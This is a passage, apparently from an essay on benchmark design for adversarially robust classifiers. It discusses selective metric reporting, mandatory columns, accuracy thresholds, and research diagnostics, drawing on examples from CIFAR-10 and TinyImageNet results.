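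A designer who can choose which metrics to publish can also select those that improved by chance. If each of 23 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a spurious improvement, the chance of at least one is 69%. So many numbers can confuse even honest readers. Guo and colleagues write that TRADES is the most robust defence on small datasets, but in their own CIFAR-10 results AWP is more accurate than TRADES under every white-box attack, scoring 50.3% under AutoAttack to TRADES's 35.5%. Their formula for accuracy under white-box attack counts the images on which the attack succeeds, while their table evidently gives the share on which it fails.

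### Columns, thresholds and diagnostics

A benchmark can require an extra number from every entry, set a minimum for it, or leave it to research papers.

A mandatory column doesn't change the ranking, and it stops designers from reporting only the additional metrics that make their defence look good. Users with different needs can sort the same table in different ways. This works when the metric is comparable across entries. Clean accuracy and the number of network runs per answer are comparable, but seconds per answer depend on the hardware.

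Columns are also comparable only if they cover the same inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports certified accuracy for all inputs, but accuracy under attack only for inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. PRBench's robustness scores have a similar restriction. If a model is right on 70% of clean inputs and withstands attack on 80% of those, its adversarial accuracy over all inputs is 56%. If its certified accuracy is 50%, the gap is 6 points, but comparing 50% with the reported 80% would suggest a gap of 30.

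A minimum threshold changes the ranking by excluding entries that fall short and ordering the rest by robust accuracy. It suits a buyer who knows, for example, that a product is useless below 90% clean accuracy. It is harder to justify on a public leaderboard, because small changes to the threshold can change the winner. In Kaulen and colleagues' TinyImageNet results, a minimum clean accuracy of 39% makes MTL-IBP the best method, with 30.67% certified accuracy. A minimum of 40% rules out both MTL-IBP networks on the front, whose clean accuracies are 39.75% and 39.80%, and SABR wins with 28.86% certified accuracy. Retraining alone could raise MTL-IBP's clean accuracy to 40%. Entrants also have no reason to improve a number once it passes the minimum.

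Research diagnostics don't need a common scale or a fixed list. A researcher can use adversarial sparsity, neuron sensitivity or the number of ReLU units that switch on and off to explain why one version of a defence works better than another, then test the explanation by changing the training method and measuring robust accuracy again. Mandatory columns suit numbers that users need to choose a model, such as clean accuracy, the accuracy of the weakest classes, the rates of wrong answers and abstentions, and the number of runs per answer. Most of Guo and colleagues' metrics are more useful as diagnostics, because a user who knows that a network's neurons react strongly to an attack still doesn't know how often its answers are wrong.
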